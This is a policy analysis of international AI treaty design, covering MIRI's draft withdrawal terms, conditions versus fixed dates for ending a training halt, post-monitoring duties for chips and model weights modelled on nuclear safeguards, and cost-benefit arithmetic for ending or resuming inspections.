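MIRI's draft AI treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would have unlimited duration, as would the version on the If Anyone Builds It website. A review conference would meet every three years after the treaty took effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty holds one every five years, but Scher and colleagues think even three years may be too long for a field that changes as fast as AI.

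Neither the website's version of the treaty nor the paper's has a clause for ending it. Under the website's version, any state can block an amendment, so one government could prevent a formal ending indefinitely. But a majority of the 15-member council could raise the training limit until it restricted nothing. The treaty would then remain in force, but its main rule would have no effect. The paper's version is stricter because amendments need consensus in a council that starts with only the United States and China.

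Even a treaty with no end date can collapse, as the INF Treaty, mentioned in a footnote in the paper, did when one party cheated and the other left. The MIRI draft therefore focuses mostly on the terms of withdrawal. A state may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms treaties, and it must give 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

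During those 12 months, the departing state must either send its advanced chip-making machines and every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to places abroad that the council approves, or permanently disable them under supervision. The remaining members also keep their claimed right to use force against it if it starts building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find.

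Their obvious weakness is that they depend on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave. The paper acknowledges that North Korea quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons despite sanctions. With AI, a year's notice could also be far too long to trust anyone. At full speed, 100,000 H100s reach the proposed ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.8 hours. A run a thousand times larger would take them 117 days, so a state could finish it well before its notice expired.

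Scher and colleagues mention some stronger options. Both sides could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters. Chips could need a licence that several governments must keep renewing, so that a departing state's hardware would stop working automatically. Or countries could put their data centers on third-party territory. The licence would apply a sunset clause to chips instead of rules, and it would make withdrawal much less attractive. But it would also let a rival switch off a country's AI during an unrelated crisis, which would be hard to accept for a government that doesn't trust the other side even with inspection reports.

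### What would show that development is safe?

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest possible conditions for lifting it: a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) that has solved problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored development project. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

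The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

Consensus and public support can at least be measured, since pollsters could ask the public and researchers already survey AI experts. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed people at every task. A treaty could require that share to fall below some figure. But many of the experts work for companies that would profit from lifting the halt, and opinions can change even if the danger hasn't.

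A safety case would be closer to evidence about the system itself. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues say an AI developer might show that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted even though it is capable. They add that developers may eventually rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

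The first argument is the easiest to check but the least useful for ending a halt, because it doesn't apply to the systems that a halt exists to prevent. MIRI's conditions need the argument from trustworthiness, but the halt makes evidence for that argument harder to gather. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. Their treaty forbids anyone to train such systems, so researchers could build up their years of successes only on weaker ones. The council could authorize larger runs for safety evaluations, but each exception would create some of the risk that the halt is supposed to prevent. I can't see a way to remove this circularity entirely, and neither draft contains one.

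Reliable evaluations (tests of what a model can do) would be a more modest condition. The treaty would already let inspectors test permitted models and use the results to revise its limits. The same tests could establish how often evaluators are wrong. Before each test program ended, evaluators would commit to a list of things the model could not do. If anyone later got the model to do something on the list, that would count as a miss. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of 29 models in a row without a miss would be below 5% (0.9²⁹). Ruling out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence would take 299 models in a row without a miss.

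That condition would be observable, and an inspectorate could start work on it right away. It would still be a record for models below the limit. Scher and colleagues also point out that new prompting methods can make an old model perform much better, so each item on the list would have to stay open for some time.

Better defences might be enough to end monitoring where the worry is misuse. Governments could measure how quickly hospitals patch their software, or how soon laboratories could detect and treat a new disease. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up, because attacking is sometimes much cheaper than defending, as with biological weapons, and because attackers may get new tools before defenders have finished using them. Governments would also learn little from these measurements about the risk from a system that escapes human control.

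Some proposals in the 2026 debate on pacing AI avoid the question. An essay in War on the Rocks considers a US-China agreement to prevent surprises, under which both sides would continue development but declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Such a regime would not need to end when AI became safe. It would last as long as both governments preferred knowing about each other's training runs to keeping their own secret. The essay predicts that this would change if one of them came to believe that a big enough lead would be permanent.

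### The case for dates and the case against

A set date is easy to agree on. A government that doubts the need for monitoring may accept ten years of it but refuse an indefinite commitment, and nobody has to judge whether AI has become safe. A date also prevents monitoring from continuing indefinitely because inspectors are never satisfied.

If AI systems could soon do most alignment research themselves, a pause of a few years might give people all the time they need. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they think the early systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem quickly, so they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten. This is a good argument because letting a halt lapse too early is harder to undo than keeping it too long.

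The bigger problem is that AI changes too fast for a date chosen in advance to track the danger. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million over 13 years, the length of the INF inspections. After only ten years, a single H100 could do in about five hours what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The trend may well slow, but nobody negotiating a date could know whether it will.

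The exemption for small clusters would have to shrink at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would reach a single chip after about two and a half years, before the first review conference. A single discovery could speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A regime in that position would need its members to decide whether to continue it, whatever its end date.

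If the end date is known, everyone also knows when to be ready. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators as it expired that Russia could sprint ahead in loading warheads onto its missiles. With AI the sprint would be shorter. A country with a million H100s running permitted work could start a run of 10²⁷ FLOP the morning after an AI treaty ended and complete it in 12 days at full speed. Both sides would know this years ahead and prepare, so the treaty's last years might look a lot like a race.

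Conditions avoid that by keeping the end date uncertain, but they may never be met. Suppose a treaty had four conditions, each with an even chance of being met within ten years and independent of the others. The chance of meeting all four in that time would be about 6%. Real conditions would tend to be met or missed together, which raises the odds, but each added condition still delays the end. If the wait seems endless, the parties may leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

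Governments can also declare a condition met because they want it to be. The Iraqi case is about the least harmful example possible, since the claim that Iraq had disarmed was largely true and supported by other evidence. A claim that alignment is solved would be much harder to check, and a government that was ahead in AI would gain much more from making it.

### Combining the two

Most of the possible compromises combine a date with a condition and differ in what happens when one is reached before the other. The Iran deal ended some restrictions on a set date or when a condition was met, whichever came first. The IAEA never reached the required conclusion about Iran's nuclear material, so the UN missile restrictions expired on their date in October 2023. Under this kind of rule, restrictions end by the set date even if the condition is never met. A treaty that ended on whichever came later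 would guarantee a minimum period and still require evidence, but it could last forever.

A renewable sunset seems a fair compromise, but its effect depends on whether supporters must act to keep the regime or opponents must act to end it. Suppose a treaty lapses every three years unless the parties renew it, and each renewal has a 90% chance. The treaty would need six renewals to last 20 years, which gives it only a 53% chance. With five-year terms, it would need three renewals and have a 73% chance. A bad year in relations between Washington and Beijing could end the treaty, whatever the state of AI. Even a successful renewal may not restore monitoring. New START was renewed, but its inspectors did not return.

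The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better model than a fixed end date. It took effect in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. Letting it lapse was not one of the options. In 1995 the members made it permanent. This approach guaranteed skeptical governments a chance to reconsider, and a deadlock would not have automatically ended the treaty. An AI treaty could schedule a similar decision after, say, five years and keep the existing rules in force until its members chose a new term.

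Dates work better for particular measures than for a whole regime. An AI agreement could let inspectors read training code for five years, unless the parties extended that right, and keep its register of chips indefinitely. A clear end date should make the intrusive measure easier to accept, and the parties would still have some monitoring after it ended. The INF Treaty worked roughly this way, since its ban and satellite monitoring continued after inspections ended. When New START expired, no other limit remained, and the same would be true if a first AI treaty expired.

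## What should continue after monitoring ends, and when should it resume?

Nuclear safeguards rarely end as completely as New START did. After safeguards on certain waste end, many governments must still tell the IAEA where that waste is.

### Nuclear duties that outlast safeguards

This duty comes from the Additional Protocol, which countries can accept on top of their basic safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) describes the duty, which covers intermediate- and high-level waste containing plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233, another isotope that can fuel a bomb. By May 15 each year, the country reports any of this waste that moved during the previous year. Before anyone processes the waste, the country must give at least 180 days' notice and state the place, dates and purpose, such as recovering plutonium.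 It need not give notice of repackaging or of treatment that doesn't separate the elements.

The sample report in the guidelines lists 15 cement blocks that together hold 35 grams of plutonium, less than half a percent of a significant quantity. The country doesn't have to measure the blocks again, because it can reuse its figures from when safeguards ended.

The work is light, but it makes secret recovery riskier. A government that wanted the plutonium back would have to skip a notice or file a false one. Either would be a breach, even if nobody could prove it had recovered any. A government with only the basic agreement could move the same blocks to a new site without telling anyone. Hogue and colleagues give this as a reason to set the concentration limits carefully.

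Inspectors can also keep some access after monitoring ends. The UK government's *Protocol Additional* (2005), which took effect in 2004, let the IAEA visit a declared waste location on 24 hours' written notice to count items, take samples and read records. The IAEA could not check declarations systematically; it needed a reason, such as an inconsistency, and normally had to let the government explain first. It could also visit decommissioned plants to confirm their status. Because Britain has nuclear weapons, its version covered only waste traded with countries that don't have them.

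*Requirements for facilities, locations, and nuclear material outside facilities*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out what American companies must do after safeguards on nuclear material end. A nuclear plant reports the change in its inventory, and sites covered by Additional Protocol reporting send yearly updates, though the IAEA can no longer inspect the material. According to the eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, which reproduces the American rules as of June 2026, the update is due by January 31 and covers the material's quantity, use and location. A company with nothing new to report must still file a "No change" report, so the regulator can notice when one is missing.

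Safeguards can also return in full, as they do for exempt material that someone wants to process. American companies may not export exempt material until the NRC tells them that safeguards have resumed. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA template covers material that a country withdraws for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of this material, and safeguards resume as soon as it returns to peaceful use. In all these cases, safeguards return because of what the owner does with the material, and nobody has to prove bad intent.

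### Counterparts for chips and models

No AI treaty is in force, and neither version of the MIRI draft specifies what the owner of a chip or model must still do after monitoring ends. The drafts propose destruction certificates, whistleblower channels and challenge inspections, but using them after monitoring ends is an inference from the nuclear rules, as are the other duties below.

The simplest duty would be to keep the destruction certificates. The IAEA template requires plants to keep their accounting records for at least five years, but an AI inspectorate could keep certificates for as long as the treaty lasts at almost no cost. If a chip recorded as destroyed later turned up in a working server, inspectors could use its serial number to find the certificate and identify the site that had faked the destruction. Certificates would not help inspectors trace a chip that was never registered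 or whose serial number had been changed.

For a retired model, the inspectorate could keep a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string calculated from the file, to identify an exact copy found on a seized drive. Changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint, so inspectors could fingerprint the file in pieces. A one-terabyte model cut into a million pieces would need only about 32 megabytes of fingerprints, and changing one weight would alter only one of them. But further training or storing the weights less precisely changes nearly every weight. To recognize a copy altered that much, inspectors would need the original for comparison, which is another reason to keep one sealed copy.

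Owners of retired clusters could be required to give notice before reassembling them. Both MIRI drafts require 14 days' notice before a chip moves, which is much shorter than the 180 days for nuclear waste. Because 1,000 H100s could reach the threshold for banned training in 12 days, the notice period should end before anyone connects the chips. Only owners who obey the rule would reveal their plans. The rule would be useful mainly because it would make secret reassembly itself a violation, which inspectors could prove by finding the chips connected, without having to establish what they had computed.

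Whistleblowers could reveal things that sensors can't, such as an engineer taking a model home before the developer deleted it. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs as highly feasible and think they could be ready within a year. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, secrecy contracts could not stop anyone from reporting a violation, and countries would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections apply whether or not the item involved is being monitored, so they would continue after monitoring of a particular model ended. They would end with the treaty unless countries had also written them into their own laws. Whistleblowing may also miss a copy that only one loyal person knows about.

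The strongest duty to keep would be to admit inspectors to a suspected site on demand, which arms control treaties call a challenge inspection. In the website's version, a majority of the council can order one, and the country must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. A day is too short to empty a building of 10,000 chips, but someone can send a model's weights over a data link in seconds. Challenge inspections would therefore be much better at finding hidden clusters than hidden weights.

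Inspections also depend on someone being willing to order them. The version in Scher and colleagues' paper requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself while they are the only council members. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and reports that countries have tended not to use formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That would work only where someone still collects data on computing, such as electricity use or chip sales, which is a reason to keep collecting it after inspectors leave.

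### Old models with new abilities

Plutonium in a sealed drum can become more useful only through outside changes, such as a cheaper way to extract it. The same is true of a stored model, but the changes that matter happen much more often.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it a web browser, prompting it better or picking the best of several answers. They estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. For most techniques it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than 20 times. Extra training to add such a skill typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

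For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% of the training compute is 10²² FLOP. That is a tenth of the post-training limit in the MIRI drafts, and an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could do that much computation in about a week. An owner could therefore make a retired model much better at some tasks without breaking a rule or using a monitored chip.

Recent results show that the software around a model can matter as much as the weights. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a test built around unfamiliar games when it ran with the test's official software, and 38.3% when two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same test, depending on the software.

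Older and weaker models may gain the most from supporting software. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI agents wrote such software for two models. The weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, improved its average score from 0.488 to 0.750, while the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash improved from 0.761 to 0.871. The paper suggests that the software mostly brought out abilities the models already had but didn't use reliably. In some cases, the software made the stronger model worse.

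A model may even be able to improve itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own failures and edited its weights in a single conversation, without training. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems then rose by 6.6 percentage points. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, such an edit might count as training, but it would use far too little computation to reach any threshold.

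None of these experiments measured help with weapons or cyberattacks, and gains on puzzles may not carry over to those tasks. But they show that a test at retirement gives only a minimum estimate of what a model can do. The draft's research restrictions cover only methods that change a model's weights, so people could keep developing better software for old models. Inspectors would therefore need to retest the sealed copies of retired models with current tools every year or two.

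The IAEA faces a slower version of this problem. Waste from reprocessing plants also contains neptunium-237, which can be used in a weapon. Reactors make only about 2% as much neptunium-237 as plutonium. In 2004 the IAEA judged that countries were separating too little neptunium to justify detailed accounting, but warned that new ways of treating waste could change this. Countries may voluntarily report the neptunium, even in waste that is no longer under safeguards.

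### Events that should bring monitoring back

An agreement could list in advance the events that reopen a case:

| Event | How inspectors might learn of it | What should resume |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a copy of a retired model | A fingerprint match or a whistleblower | Monitoring of that model, and checks on others from the same developer |
| Researchers find a cheaper way to train | Publications, or a required report | Monitoring of every cluster that has become large enough to matter |
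| An old model shows a new dangerous ability | Repeat tests | Monitoring of that model and of others built from it |
| Inspectors find an undeclared site | Satellite images, power use or a challenge inspection | Monitoring of other sites that the same country had got released |

If a copy of a model's weights turns up, inspectors first need to know when it was made. If it was made before monitoring ended, their unbroken record was wrong, and they should also doubt that record for every other model it covered. A copy made afterward may be only one developer's breach. If the copy is already on the internet, inspectors should focus on finding out who released it.

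A training method that needs less compute affects every country at once. If a discovery cut the compute needed tenfold, 16 exempt H100s could do in 73 days what had taken them two years. Inspectors would have to return to clusters whose owners had done nothing wrong. A company that made such a discovery might also keep it secret for commercial reasons. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for researchers to report such discoveries when they make them by accident. That channel would need to stay open after monitoring had ended.

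The discovery of an undeclared site casts doubt on earlier decisions to end monitoring elsewhere in the country. Baker and colleagues treat checking for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the known ones, because a country can account fully for its known data centers and still have hidden ones. If inspectors had released several old data centers from monitoring because the country's chip register seemed complete, they would have to revisit those decisions. If some of the hidden chips had destruction certificates, inspectors would also have to recheck every certificate from the same shredding site.

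The events that restart monitoring should be facts that rivals can check, such as a matching fingerprint, a serial number or a test score above an agreed line. Otherwise the parties could have a dispute like the one over whether UN sanctions on Iran had returned. Monitoring could resume automatically when a listed event occurred, and lapse after three months unless inspectors confirmed the event. That would avoid a vote at the start, when a government with something to hide has most to gain from delay.

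Inspectors also have to be available to return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. So an inspectorate that let its specialists go when monitoring ended would struggle to hire them back quickly. Keeping a small team to retest old models would also help keep specialists available.

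### When ending is worth the risk

Suppose, as in the example of the agency that fears blame, that monitoring an item costs $10 million a year, but that misuse of it would cause $100 billion of harm. Ending monitoring pays only if

rise in the yearly chance of misuse × $100 billion < $10 million

so the rise must be less than 1 in 10,000. What counts is the rise, not the chance itself. If a model had a 1 in 500 chance of misuse each year under monitoring and a 1 in 480 chance without it, the rise would be 1 in 12,000. Ending would pay, even though the model was quite dangerous, because the monitoring was doing little to prevent misuse. Monitoring can even add risk. An inspectorate that holds copies of models is one more place to steal them from.

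Keeping a few cheap duties can make it worthwhile to end the expensive ones. Suppose that ending everything would raise the yearly chance of misuse by 1.5 in 10,000, and that reports, fingerprints and a whistleblower channel would cost $500,000 a year and prevent 60% of that rise:

| Choice | Yearly cost of monitoring | Expected yearly harm from the rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full monitoring | $10 million | None | $10 million |
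| End everything | None | $15 million | $15 million |
| Keep only the cheap duties | $0.5 million | $6 million | $6.5 million |

The same arithmetic applies to resuming monitoring. Bringing inspectors back for three months would cost about $2.5 million, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of misuse by more than 1 in 40,000. At these figures, resuming inspections would be worth the money even with many false alarms.

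### When ending can't be undone

The rule becomes much stricter if inspectors can't return. Suppose a retired item is probably harmless but has a chance q of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, ending monitoring would raise the yearly chance of misuse by 1 in 1,000, an expected harm of $100 million a year. The danger would last ten years, and inspectors will know in a year whether it exists.

If they can resume monitoring then, ending it now saves $10 million and risks q × $100 million, so ending it is worthwhile if q is below 10%. In that case, the average rise is below 1 in 10,000, as before.

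If they can't resume, ending now risks ten years of harm, or q × $1,000 million. Waiting a year costs $10 million, plus another $90 million for nine more years of monitoring if the item turns out to be dangerous. In millions of dollars, ending now pays only if

1,000q < 10 + 90q

which means q must be below about 1.1%. The average rise must then be below about 1 in 91,000, which is roughly nine times stricter.

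Chips are closer to the first case because inspectors can come back and count them, although they won't know what the chips did in the meantime. Weights are closer to the second because inspectors may never be able to repair a gap in the records. A model should therefore have to pass a stricter test than a cluster that could do the same harm. The IAEA's experts wanted a margin of similar size, tenfold, for plutonium in waste.

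### The weakness of the probabilities

All of this depends on how much the danger from AI rises if an inspectorate stops watching one old data center, and nobody knows that. Scher and colleagues cite well-known estimates of the danger, such as Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's 10 to 25%, but those are guesses about the whole future of AI. No survey of experts could provide the narrower estimate that an inspectorate would need.

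Small disagreements would reverse the decision. If one analyst put the rise at 1 in 3,000 and another at 1 in 30,000, the first would expect $33 million of harm a year and the second $3.3 million. It would take a long time to learn from experience who was right. Inspectors would need about 30,000 model-years without a case, such as 1,000 unmonitored models over 30 years, to be 95% confident that the rate of misuse is below 1 in 10,000 a year. That estimate assumes that they would notice every case and that the models are much alike.

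The size of the harm is just as uncertain. If it is $1 trillion, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. If the harm is human extinction, which is what worries Scher and colleagues, any large enough dollar figure would keep monitoring in place permanently, so the calculation doesn't help anyone decide.

Splitting the rise in risk into parts is more useful. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone tries to misuse an item, an attempt succeeds 5% of the time without monitoring, and monitoring would stop 40% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Ending monitoring then raises the annual risk by 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 in 5,000, and monitoring should continue. If monitoring would stop only 10% of those attempts, the rise is 1 in 20,000 and ending it is worthwhile.

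Inspectors can measure the last of these figures by having a team hide a few chips or a test file and recording how often the monitors find them. Baker and colleagues want such teams to attack proposed verification methods before governments rely on them. The other two figures would remain guesses, and a tenfold error in either could reverse the decision. They matter less when an inspectorate with a fixed budget must choose among similar items. If the same guesses apply to all of them, it can start by ending the monitoring that performed worst in these drills relative to its cost.
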